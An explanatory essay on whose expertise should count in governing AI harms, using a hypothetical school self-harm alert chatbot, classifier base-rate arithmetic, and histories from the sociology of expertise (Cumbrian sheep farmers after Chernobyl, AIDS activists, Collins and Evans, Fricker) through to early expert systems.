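# Whose expertise counts in governing AI harms: technologists, domain specialists and rights advocates

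## The parties and the four decisions they contest

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems score people for risk, sort photographs, answer questions and provide companionship to lonely people, and some of them hurt people. Several groups claim to know what went wrong and what should happen next. Engineers know how the system works. Child-protection workers, doctors and victim-support staff understand the injuries, lawyers know which rights are affected, and the injured people know what happened to them. These groups often disagree, and a company, a legislature or a court has to decide whose account to act on.

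Most of these disagreements concern four decisions: what counts as the harm, how to measure it, which errors to accept, and whether to launch, change or stop a system. A person may know a lot about one of these decisions and very little about another.

The decisions now arise in most large companies. According to figures cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), 72% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index named AI as a material risk in their annual reports in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The paper also counts 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 in which an AI system contributed to harm. About two thirds of these come from a monitor that gathers news reports, so the count depends heavily on what journalists cover.

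### Who claims to know

Technologists, including machine-learning engineers, data scientists and security researchers, owe their standing to building or studying computer systems. They can judge what a system can do, how often it fails, and whether a plausible safeguard would work. Many work for the company whose product is under discussion, which gives them access to the system and a financial interest in its sale. University researchers usually have less at stake in a product's launch, though some depend on company grants, and academic security researchers are rewarded for breaking systems.

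American securities filings offer some evidence of how far a company's interest shapes its view of harm, which is otherwise hard to see from outside. Listed companies must disclose the risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared those disclosures with 1,901 of the incidents. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2% of social system harms, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. Half of the incidents belonged to a type that the company did not mention before the event or in its next filing. That share falls to 42% when the risks are sorted into seven broad categories instead of 24, and companies need not disclose harms to other people unless those harms matter to investors.

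Domain specialists, such as child-protection workers, clinicians and victim-support staff, work directly with the harm. They know how abuse or illness unfolds, which cases are never reported, and what happens to a person after a report is made. They can also recognise when a measurement is misleading. At a 2020 panel on ethics in government AI, covered in Nextgov's *Who Should Lead AI Development*, Richard Eng, an engineer at the non-profit research organisation MITRE, described medical models that score 90% on every statistical measure but make no sense to anyone who understands the disease. Eng wanted the person in charge to know the field and the consequences of a wrong answer, while the two data scientists who spoke both wanted a data scientist in charge.

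Specialists have interests too. A charity may depend on donations, government grants or money from the technology companies it advises, and an agency may want a tool that eases its caseload. Specialists also tend to see an unrepresentative sample of people. A clinician meets those who come to the clinic, and may overestimate how common their problems are among everyone else.

Rights specialists are lawyers and advocates who know civil, human or children's rights. They can explain what the law forbids, what remedy an injured person has, and how a power that a government takes for one purpose may spread to another. They can also see the same event quite differently from other experts. *Expertise, policy-making and democracy* (Christensen, Holst and Molander, 2022) describes how epidemiologists saw the mass demonstrations of the Covid-19 pandemic as super-spreader events, while legal experts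 saw them as an exercise of free expression and association. Advocacy groups' donors and members expect a consistent position, which can make it hard for the groups to concede that a particular intrusion is worth it.

Lawyers often start from a fundamental right and work out the harms that follow when someone violates it. Scholars had begun to question who has the authority to identify privacy harms this way, so *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) instead draws on the views of college and university students. These students were likely to have encountered AI that predicts who will drop out of a course or recommends candidates for a job.

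Those students have lived experience, which is knowledge people hold because of what has happened to them. Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, call such people, and those close to them, "experiential experts". Their best example comes from Togo, where the government used machine learning on mobile phone records to choose who would receive cash during the pandemic. Specialists in privacy and development had worried about surveillance, consent and the re-identification of anonymous data, while people in rural villages worried that their spouse, household or neighbours would find out something sensitive.

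The interviewers nearly missed this because they began by asking villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and got little response. The villagers had plenty to say once the interviewers explained the records with pictures and stories and asked how people would feel if a husband or wife saw the records. Kahn and Kohli do not rank one set of worries above the other. They compare the problem to building an aeroplane, where passengers judge comfort and structural engineers judge whether the wings will hold. The comparison is a little too simple, since comfort and wing strength seldom conflict, whereas a measure that protects one child online may expose another.

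Lived experience also has limits. Few people speak publicly about an injury, and they may differ from those who stay silent. Some who speak are seeking compensation or a change in the law.

One person can belong to several of these groups. *DisaBench* (2026), a test for disability harms in language models, comes from a team that combines lived experience of disability with skill in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). The team members work for an organisation that develops AI, and they acknowledge that this may give them a motive, conscious or not, to frame harms in ways their employer can fix. They also had no direct experience of deafness and relied on workshop participants and published work.

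### Being believed, being obeyed and having a seat

A person has epistemic authority on a question when others treat their word as settling it or as carrying special weight. This authority is limited to a domain, so a virologist's authority on viruses does not extend to plumbing. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) distinguishes people whom others believe to be much better informed from people who really are. For example, others can believe a confident amateur over a caseworker who knows more.

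Outsiders can rarely check a person's knowledge directly, so they tend to rely on credentials. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who qualified with at least two years of work on AI risk or at least three substantial publications. Among those with a recorded employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at the companies building the most advanced AI. Two participants came from Africa. The entry criteria are defensible for a survey about a very wide range of risks, but having suffered an AI harm would not by itself have qualified anyone.

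Legal power is separate from expertise. Philosophers distinguish theoretical authorities from practical ones, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004). A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe something, while a directive from a practical authority is a reason to act. Sometimes one person has both kinds of authority. Jäger's example is the head of a fire department, who has the right to command because she knows about fires. Often different people hold them. During the pandemic, as Christensen and colleagues recount, governments in Belgium and the Netherlands at times declined to adopt the strict measures that experts urged, while Norway and Denmark went further than their epidemiologists recommended. In other fields governments have given experts the decision, as many have done by letting central banks set interest rates. A security researcher may therefore convince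 every member of a parliamentary committee of a finding and still lose the vote, possibly for good reasons, because the committee also has to weigh matters on which the researcher has no special knowledge.

Representation concerns who takes part, and taking part does not guarantee being believed. A company may invite a survivor of abuse onto its advisory board but still treat her remarks as feelings while accepting its engineers' remarks as findings. She can also claim a seat without claiming superior knowledge, on the ground that people who bear the consequences of a decision should have a say in it. But no one elected her to speak for other survivors, and another survivor may want the opposite.

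### One school, four decisions

Suppose a school district gives its pupils a homework chatbot that also scans what they type and alerts staff when a message suggests that a pupil may be at risk of self-harm.

The parties disagree about what could go wrong. The seller's engineers list wrong answers, outages and data leaks. The school counsellor worries that a pupil will confide in the chatbot late at night and stop talking to anyone else. A children's rights lawyer worries that the police might one day demand the records of what pupils confided. A pupil fears that an alert will tell her parents something she has told nobody.

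Real lists of AI harms differ too. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms and build a list of harms from them, without starting from any expert catalogue. They compared this list with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which researchers compiled from published frameworks. The Reddit list fully covered 13 of the repository's 24 categories, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. Reddit users also described harms that the repository lacks, such as unfair treatment of gig workers by pay algorithms and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

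Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The researchers, most of them at Google, checked 50 of the posts the model had kept and judged that 35 belonged. The list is useful as a hint of what specialists overlook, but it is weak evidence of how common any item on it is.

Measuring the harm takes two steps. Somebody must first turn a vague idea into an explicit definition, and then build the instrument. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge AI researchers to keep these steps separate. In the school, the definition has to settle whether "I'm dying of boredom", a dark song lyric or a sudden calm after weeks of despair counts. Counsellors and pupils can argue about that without reading code. If nobody writes the definition down, the choices are built into the software, where few people besides technologists can find them.

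The instrument here is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new items into categories such as "danger" and "no danger". Wallach and colleagues consider who should label examples of demeaning text. Linguists would bring skill at spotting patterns, members of the demeaned group would bring their experience, and hired online workers would probably cost least but need more training. The school faces the same choice between psychologists, pupils and cheap labour, and each group's labels would give the classifier a somewhat different definition of danger.

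Machine learning researchers consult specialists mostly at this labelling stage. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers that used terms such as "domain expert" in their titles. They found 84 instances of experts supplying data or explaining an established process, and four of experts helping to decide what the system should predict and how people should use it. Communities have had even less of a role. According to *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), there is little work on turning community members' lived experience into definitions for a test.

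Deciding which errors are acceptable takes some arithmetic. Suppose the district's pupils type 1,000,000 messages in a term, 100 of which come from a pupil in real danger. The classifier catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900.

| | Danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alert | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

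The base rate is the share of all items checked that are what the program is looking for, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the program wrongly flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. Over a term of 65 school days, staff would receive about 155 alerts a day, of which one or two would be correct.

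A salesman could truthfully say that the program catches 90% of dangerous messages and classifies 99% of all messages correctly, though a program that never raised an alert would be correct 99.99% of the time. Google therefore warns developers against relying on overall accuracy when they are looking for something rare. The program's precision is low because dangerous messages are so rare. If it checked 1,000 messages from pupils already in a counsellor's care, 100 of which signalled danger, it would raise 99 alerts, and 90 would be right. For half of the alerts across the whole district to be right, with 90 dangerous messages still caught, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

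Engineers can usually make a classifier more cautious by raising its threshold, the score at which it sounds an alert. This reduces false alarms but misses more pupils in danger. The right threshold depends on what happens after an alert. If a counsellor glances at the message and moves on, 155 a day might be bearable. If a police officer visits the pupil's home, the same number would be disastrous. The counsellor has a view on how much trust a false alarm destroys, and pupils know whether they would stop typing anything honest.

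Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether such judgments are part of a scientist's job. Richard Rudner held in 1953 that they are, because anyone who accepts a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should supply probabilities and leave the decision to those who will use them. A doctor vaccinating a child and a vet vaccinating a monkey can then use the same estimate of a vaccine's safety and weigh the risk differently. On Jeffrey's view, the school's engineers would score each message and the district would choose the threshold.

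Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, thinks this comes too late for classifiers. The builders decide how much weight to give each kind of error while they train the program, because the data alone do not determine which model to prefer, and setting those weights takes a judgment about social values. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, defend the opposing view that scientists can set their standards of evidence without appeal to social values. But their defence concerns the acceptance of scientific claims, which they separate from practical decisions. An alert about a pupil is a practical decision, so their argument does little to support a seller who calls the threshold purely technical.

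Another question is whose values should count. In medicine, according to *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, doctors tend to value outcomes differently from patients, and the patients' views ultimately matter more. This applies only partly to pupils, since some are young and some are in danger. Values alone do not determine the threshold, and Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue that nobody can set one sensibly without knowing the base rate. In the school, that number has to come from counsellors and health surveys, because the engineers cannot know it before the system runs.

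The last decision is whether to launch the system, change it or switch it off. All the knowledge used in the earlier decisions is relevant, as are facts that have hardly come up: how many counsellors the district employs, whether the contract lets it leave, and what the school did before it had any alerts. The lawyer may show that the data store is unlawful. The engineers may show that a fix the parents demand, such as blocking every mention of death, would also block a lesson on *Hamlet*. But the school board signs the contract, the seller can withdraw the product, and a regulator or a court may be able to stop it. Unless the contract forbids it, the seller can also change the threshold in a routine software update without telling anyone at the school.

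## How sociologists of science explain who is treated as an expert, 1983 to 2007

A seller who changes the school's alert threshold without telling anyone is treating the change as an engineering matter to which counsellors and parents have nothing to add. Professions have long made similar claims about their own areas of work. In the 1980s sociologists began to study how such claims succeed, and by 2002 some of them were asking which claims should succeed.

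### Boundary-work

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, examined how scientists separate science from other activities in practice, when money, jobs or public trust depend on the distinction. Philosophers had long looked for a feature that sets science apart, such as Karl Popper's requirement that evidence be able to refute a scientific theory. Gieryn instead described "boundary-work", which means crediting science with selected qualities so that a rival activity falls outside it.

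Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian Britain. Tyndall's rivals were the Church, which had power over education, and engineers, who got the credit for steam engines and telegraphs. When he argued against the Church, he presented science as useful and based on observed facts. When he argued against the engineers, he presented it as theoretical and above mere usefulness, and asked what practical value anyone could find in Homer's *Iliad*. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science has all of these qualities and Tyndall picked the ones that suited each opponent. This did not always work. When Tyndall advised the Board of Trade on lighthouses, the Board followed its engineers instead.

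Tyndall was trying to expand into areas that others controlled. A group can also use boundary-work to protect a monopoly, by labeling its competitors amateurs or pseudo-scientists. Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh did this to the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. The phrenologist George Combe invited the public to observe nature and judge for themselves. The philosopher William Hamilton replied that the public was too ignorant to follow the finer points.

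A profession may also try to protect its autonomy by blaming outsiders for the bad consequences of its work. In 1982 a panel of the American National Academy of Sciences considered whether Soviet forces were benefiting from American research. It concluded that basic university research had contributed very little and that the government should leave it unrestricted. Its report also argued for more generous funding because basic research underpins American technology.

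The seller in the school example could do all of this by presenting the chatbot as a better listener than a counsellor, dismissing the counsellor's doubts as anecdotes, and saying that the district is responsible for whatever staff do with an alert. The counsellor could also dismiss the engineers as people who have never met a suicidal child.

Boundary-work explains how a group wins authority, but not whether the group deserves it. For example, the Edinburgh anatomists were right to reject phrenology, even though they were also defending their own positions.

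### The sheep farmers

After the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the British uplands. Scientists and ministers said the effects would be negligible. But in May, officials found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, the high open hills of north-west England. The limit was 1,000. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, the restrictions affected about 9,000 farms and a fifth of the country's sheep.

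After three weeks the government extended the ban indefinitely, though over a smaller area. The Food Standards Agency was still surveying restricted areas in Cumbria and North Wales in the summers of 2010 and 2011, and the last controls ended in 2012.

*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) drew on interviews with the Cumbrian hill farmers to explain why the three-week forecast was wrong. The forecast came from studies of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up. The fells have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it and contaminating the sheep.

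Researchers, not the farmers, found this mistake over the next two years as they looked for the reason contamination stayed high. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known all along and that the government had ignored their warnings. So the failure began among scientists, with one kind of specialist not listening to another.

The farmers knew about sheep and grazing. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley pastures until caesium levels fell. The farmers knew that valley grass was scarce, that the flocks would strip it within days, and that the next year's lambs would suffer too. One official suggested feeding the sheep straw, but a farmer said they would not eat it.

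The clearest test was an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread different amounts on plots of hillside, fenced sheep in on each plot and planned to compare the animals. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the comparison. The scientists went ahead but later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

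Wynne argues that the farmers were ignored because of the form their knowledge took. They had learned it by word of mouth and apprenticeship, it varied from one valley to the next, and it was about coping with things that nobody controls. The scientists expected documents, standard measurements and firm predictions, and did not recognise anything else as possible evidence. The farmers judged the scientists by whether their predictions came true, whether they admitted mistakes and whom they worked for, and the scientists did badly on all three.

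The farmers had a weaker case about the source of the caesium. Many believed it came from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear plant, which had suffered a serious reactor fire in 1957 and had a reputation for secrecy. The scientists could test this because fallout contains two forms of caesium that decay at different speeds. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years and caesium-134 about two years, so the ratio of the first to the second rises with age. Fresh material from Chernobyl had a ratio of about two to one, and a typical Sellafield sample about ten to one. The scientists announced that the deposits matched Chernobyl.

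They later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, with the rest coming from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers who said that some of the caesium had been there before the accident were therefore right, though those who thought Chernobyl was merely an excuse were wrong. The ministry had made the farmers more suspicious. When they asked for measurements from the fell tops before 1986, it first sent them figures from after the accident, and then some from the coast.

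A reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* criticised a book of research that seemed to take this study of Cumbrian farmers as its model. The reviewer thought the book showed, unsurprisingly, that local people had great difficulty understanding science and distrusted experts. That does not fit the bentonite trial, where the farmers' prediction came true. But much of the evidence about Cumbria consists of the farmers' own accounts, and nobody compared the accuracy of all their predictions with that of the scientists' predictions.

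### The AIDS activists

The farmers mostly kept their doubts about Sellafield private, partly because relatives and neighbours worked there. Americans with AIDS and their allies spoke out publicly, and in the late 1980s they forced their way into the design of clinical trials. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) identifies four ways they made researchers take them seriously.

AIDS activists began by learning the scientific vocabulary. Mark Harrington, who had been writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for the protest group ACT UP. Brenda Lein, an activist in San Francisco, read a foot-high stack of papers about ten times before it made sense. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first lecture, but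 he later considered Harrington an important contributor.

The activists also established themselves as the voice of the patients. Demonstrations of more than 1,000 people outside the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1988 and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1990 got officials' attention. The activists had a steadier source of power in researchers' need for patients to join the trials and follow the rules.

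The activists made both ethical and methodological arguments. Early trials had enrolled mostly middle-class white men. They said that everyone with the disease deserved a fair chance at experimental drugs, and that results from such a narrow group might not apply to anyone else. Researchers who wanted uniform groups of patients then had to answer both arguments.

Finally, the activists took sides in an existing dispute among doctors. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale authority on clinical trials, had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients to get a clean result, with "pragmatic" trials, which accept the messiness of ordinary treatment. Terry Sutton, an activist, wanted to join a trial of a drug that he hoped would save his sight. The rules excluded him because he had taken another drug for the same condition, which might have biased the statistics. The activists replied that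 strict rules led desperate patients to lie about their history or take other medicines secretly, so the data were not clean anyway. They were well placed to know this because patients were more likely to tell them than the researchers.

The activists won broader entry criteria for AIDS drug trials, more varied groups of patients and permission for participants to take other medicines. They gained full votes on the NIH committees that oversaw the trials and places at FDA advisory meetings. They also helped widen the definition of AIDS to include conditions that affect women. Epstein shows that researchers accepted the activists' arguments, but he does not show that the new trials produced better treatments.

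The activists also had unusual advantages. Many of their leaders were white, middle-class, well-educated men, and the gay rights movement had given them organisations, money and political experience. The Cumbrian farmers had far fewer of these advantages.

Success also divided activists who could talk to virologists from those who could not. Some leaders moved towards supporting the strict trials they had once attacked, because they wanted firm evidence about which drugs worked. Others accused them of having been seduced by science. One activist who went on to medical school said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

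### How far expertise extends

These studies made it hard for sociologists to say why anyone should listen to scientists in particular, if farmers and patients could know things that scientists did not and scientists owed part of their standing to boundary-work. Harry Collins had helped to create this problem. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he recalled that his group's early work became swamped by postmodernism, which had an "antiscience flavor".

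Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguished two problems. The problem of legitimacy is that the public will not accept decisions made by a closed circle of official experts. They thought sociologists had solved this by showing that other people have knowledge to contribute. They thought sociologists had no answer to the problem of extension, which is how far to open these decisions to other people.

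Their own answer treats expertise as something real, which people acquire through long practice in a specialised field (what builders of AI systems had by then long called a "domain"). It comes in several kinds:

- Contributory expertise is enough knowledge to do the work of the field.
- Interactional expertise is enough knowledge to hold an interesting conversation with those who do the work, without being able to do it. Their model was themselves: sociologists who spend years among physicists and still cannot do the physics.
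- Referred expertise is experience of one field that helps in another. The manager of a huge physics project may never have built its detectors, but having done real research elsewhere, the manager knows what it involves.

Collins and Evans give little weight to certificates. They regard the farmers as experts without diplomas, and they reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction. By the same reasoning, a distinguished scientist speaking outside their specialism is an ordinary member of the public.

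Experience alone does not make someone an expert either. They point out that a person may have vast experience of lying in bed in the morning without being an expert at it, since anyone could do it just as well immediately. They have more trouble with astrology because it takes skill and practice. They exclude it because it has no connection with the sciences that bear on public decisions, and they admit that they have little more to say about which fields should count.

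On this account, the scientists in Cumbria lacked the interactional expertise they needed to learn from the farmers. Two groups can combine their knowledge if at least one of them has this expertise, and if neither does, they need a go-between who can speak to both. The AIDS activists acquired it themselves. Interactional expertise does not guarantee accuracy, however. Wynne's paper wrongly gives the half-life of caesium-134 as less than a year, an error that does not affect the argument but is the kind that someone who worked with the isotope would have caught.

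Collins and Evans also separate the technical side of a decision from the political side. If London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers, the financiers would have gained the right to a say as owners of the sheep, but the knowledge of sheep would have stayed with the farmers. People with a stake in a decision can vote on it or have a lawyer speak for them, but a skill can only be exercised by someone who has it.

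Collins and Evans's approach sometimes means less public involvement. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the chairman said that anyone still unconvinced would never be convinced. Other specialists noticed that there were no rails beyond the point of impact and no wheels on the flask's wagon. Rails might have pierced the flask, and wheels might have dug in and made the collision worse. Very few viewers could have known this. Collins and Evans would have had specialists judge the test, including experts from environmental groups.

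Several sociologists replied to Collins and Evans in 2003, and their most important objection concerned who decides what the question is. Jasanoff's *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) argued that people take part in technical decisions to supply missing knowledge, but also to hold experts to account and to challenge the questions experts have been asked, since a correct answer to the wrong question is of little use. Wynne's *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) similarly objected that Collins and Evans assumed everyone agreed what the issue was, and that it was a question of fact. In Cumbria, the ministry was asking when the caesium would fall below the limit, but the farmers also wanted to know whether they could believe anything the authorities said about Sellafield.

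Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, criticised Collins and Evans for starting with small groups of specialists disputing esoteric matters such as gravitational waves. Almost nobody outside physics has a stake in how physicists phrase a question about gravitational waves, so starting there makes it easy to miss how the framing of a question matters.

Collins and Evans answered in the same journal, in *King Canute Meets the Beach Boys* (2003). They accepted that the public should help decide which questions matter, but maintained that this does not determine who can help answer a technical question. Their original paper had already conceded that specialists on genetically modified crops might have been asked questions that did not match the public's concerns. In a later summary, they describe their theory as a defence against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion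 of experts.

This answer is reasonable if the technical and political sides can be separated. The school's alert threshold shows how that can be difficult, because the number depends partly on values. Anyone who declares the threshold technical also settles who may discuss it, which is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense.

### Epistemic injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker considers the subject from the perspective of people others fail to believe, and describes two ways of wronging someone as a knower.

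Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson, the black man on trial for rape in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The evidence shows that he is innocent, but the white jurors cannot bring themselves to take his word over a white woman's.

Hermeneutical injustice happens earlier, when a society lacks the concepts a person needs to understand an experience because people like her have had little part in shaping its shared concepts. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could not explain why she had left, and the authorities turned her down. Other women at a meeting about her case had been through the same thing, and they chose to call it "sexual harassment".

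Neither idea fits the sheep farmers perfectly. Fricker's central cases involve prejudice about a person's social identity, such as race or sex, and she excludes honest mistakes about someone's reliability. The scientists may have looked down on the farmers, and one farmer thought they must take everyone for fools. But Wynne's explanation, that the scientists could not recognise unwritten knowledge as evidence, would hold even if they had felt no contempt.

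### Experts, witnesses and citizens

Suppose that the school invites a former pupil who once harmed herself to advise on the chatbot. Is she there as an expert?

Collins and Evans would ask what she has practised. If she has spent years supporting other young people in danger, she probably has contributory expertise, and the engineers should treat her warning that pupils go quiet before a crisis much as they would a psychologist's. If she knows only her own case, their scheme gives her no technical standing beyond it. She still has a say as a citizen, as do the pupils and their parents.

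This leaves out what she knows as a witness. Her memory of the night she nearly told someone is not a skill that others could acquire by practice. Her word carries special weight on what happened to her and what it was like, but much less on how often it happens to others. Fricker's work mostly concerns people in this position. If the staff discount her memory because they think that troubled girls exaggerate, they do her an injustice and also lose information. She may also be describing a harm that has no name yet, in which case the engineers won't have it on their list of things to measure.

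Survivors may therefore speak as witnesses, as citizens and sometimes as experts. The activists Epstein studied spoke in all three roles, and they were most persuasive when the roles supported each other. The roles can also conflict, as when activists who had become experts lost touch with the patients they spoke for.

The case is harder when the people a problem directly affects are mistaken about a technical point. Around 2002 many British parents believed that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella had caused their children's autism. Collins and Evans noted that almost no scientists supported the claim, and large studies have since found no link. A parent can know precisely when a child stopped talking, but finding out whether this happens more often after vaccination requires data on thousands of children.

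Gieryn's account does not help decide who was right here, just as it did not with phrenology. Wynne's account would lead an investigator to ask why the parents distrusted the authorities, and whether officials had claimed more certainty than they had. For Jasanoff, the evidence on autism would still leave open other questions the parents may have been asking, such as how seriously doctors take reports of side effects. Collins and Evans would let the parents keep their votes but give them no part in judging the studies. On Fricker's view, doctors owed the parents a hearing free of prejudice, but could still reject their claims afterwards. None of these accounts requires anyone to agree that the vaccine causes autism.

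### Judging a claim to expertise

The most useful practical test that follows from these accounts is to ask exactly what the question is and whether the person's experience covers it. The government's scientists knew how caesium behaves in clay soils but were asked about peat. An engineer who has tuned spam filters may likewise lack the relevant experience when the messages come from frightened teenagers.

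The next test of expertise is the person's record. The farmers justifiably lost faith in scientists who had been confidently wrong twice. A forecast, such as the farmers' warning about the fences, is better evidence of expertise than an explanation after the event. The school could ask both the seller and the counsellor to write down how many alerts they expect in the first month and how many they expect to be genuine.

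What a person knows about a harm also depends on how many cases they have seen and how they came to see them. One pupil's story can prove that a harm is possible. A counsellor who has seen 300 cases knows more about its patterns, though only among pupils who sought help.

Anyone who speaks for other people should be able to say who chose them and what happens when those people disagree. Epstein's activists found these questions hard to answer, and many charities and companies would too.

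When someone says that a matter is purely technical, or that only those who have lived through it can understand it, it is worth asking what the speaker would gain from agreement. Having something to gain does not make the claim false. The anatomists had much to gain from rejecting phrenology, but they were right that skulls do not reveal character.

Finally, listeners can check their own judgments. If the school board dismissed the former pupil's warning but would not have dismissed the same warning from the seller's chief engineer, it needs a reason that concerns the evidence.

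## How AI builders came to call other professions domain experts, 1970s to 2026

Engineers who build AI systems usually call someone like a school counsellor a "domain expert". The phrase grew out of early research on artificial intelligence. *The logic of domains* (Ribes, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) quotes a 1959 paper on the General Problem Solver, a program that applied the same reasoning steps to any "problem domain" once someone had supplied the domain's rules. The program could solve logic problems and some chess problems. In the 1970s researchers turned to messier subjects, such as medicine, and had to ask other professionals for help.

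### Writing down what doctors know

Researchers called the resulting programs expert systems. One of the best known was Mycin, which began at Stanford University as Shortliffe's medical dissertation. A doctor typed in a patient's symptoms, and the program worked out which bacteria were probably responsible and recommended an antibiotic. It used if-then rules. For example, if a patient had a primary blood infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, then there was suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, for a type called bacteroides. Mycin's builders gave rules these numbers because doctors often have to act on incomplete evidence.

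Mycin's rules came mainly from doctors at Stanford's medical school. A "knowledge engineer" asked an expert how they reached a conclusion and turned the answer into rules. Mycin's builders published very little about these doctors or the interviews. They did state that they assumed an expert could give, for any conclusion, a rule containing all the relevant reasons. They also warned that the method would not suit fields that had not agreed on basic terms.

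William Clancey worked among these researchers from 1974 to 1987. In *The Conceptual Nature of Knowledge, Situations, and Activity* (1997), he recalled that they understood that a physician knew more than the program did, but assumed that the rest "simply consisted of more rules". On that assumption, they could correct a mistake by doing another interview.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, wrote that expert systems like Mycin handle a single task and often contain no statement of where their knowledge runs out. Practitioners said such a program could "fall off the knowledge cliff", meaning that it did well on familiar cases but failed abruptly on a case just outside its subject.

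### What the knowledge engineers left out

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories and published her findings in 1993. Roy's *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, written for a history of computing course at MIT, summarises how the engineers' idea of knowledge differed from social scientists'.

The engineers, usually graduate students, thought it was obvious what knowledge is. They believed that experts have it and novices lack it, that it consists of rules, and that it is the same everywhere. They assumed that everything useful was in the expert's head. Social scientists thought much useful knowledge lay in how people organise their work and in habits they cannot easily describe.

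The engineers' methods matched their assumptions. They interviewed experts but did not watch them work, so they could not check whether the experts did what they said they did. Most systems drew on one expert, whom the engineers treated as representative of the whole field. Suppose a doctor says she chooses an antibiotic from the laboratory results, but in practice she also listens to a nurse who says the patient looks worse than yesterday. The interview would produce a rule about laboratory results that leaves out the nurse's contribution.

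The scientists in Cumbria missed the farmers' knowledge because they didn't listen to them, whereas the knowledge engineers sought out experts and spent long hours with them but still failed to capture their unwritten knowledge.

In a companion article, Forsythe reported that the engineers also left out parts of their own work when they described it. She linked this to their selective interviewing and to the knowledge cliff, which they regarded as a purely technical problem but she thought came partly from their unspoken assumptions. The *Panel on Knowledge Engineering* (1989) described the knowledge engineer's own job as an "art", which suggests that its members did not expect a list of rules to capture their own skill.

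Roy partly defends the engineers. Their software accepted only formal rules, so they unsurprisingly came to think of knowledge as whatever fits into a rule. Other AI researchers understood the problem better. In 1993, Randall Davis, who had worked on Mycin, and others acknowledged that any way of representing knowledge leaves something out. The laboratories Forsythe studied were academic, and commercial teams may have worked differently.

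It is hard to tell how much damage the omissions did. Roy notes that users often resisted expert systems that performed well in technical tests, and Forsythe's findings offer one explanation. According to Tom Gruber's *Knowledge Acquisition*, the main obstacle was the difficulty of capturing an expert's knowledge, which builders called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Businesses preferred ordinary databases because tables of facts are much easier to build and maintain. A company could therefore have had good reason to reject an expert system even if the rules captured the expert's knowledge perfectly.

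### Computing as the go-between

Ribes and colleagues argue that the word "domain" itself gives computer scientists an advantage. Calling biology a domain implies that it is one of several, each limited to its own subject, and that something outside the domains, such as a method or a tool, works across all of them. Computer scientists usually put their own work in that position.

A general tool contains no knowledge of any particular subject, so someone has to supply it. Because specialists' knowledge is tied to their own field, it also has to be turned into a form a computer can use. Both jobs require a person who understands computing, and that person becomes the go-between for every other profession.

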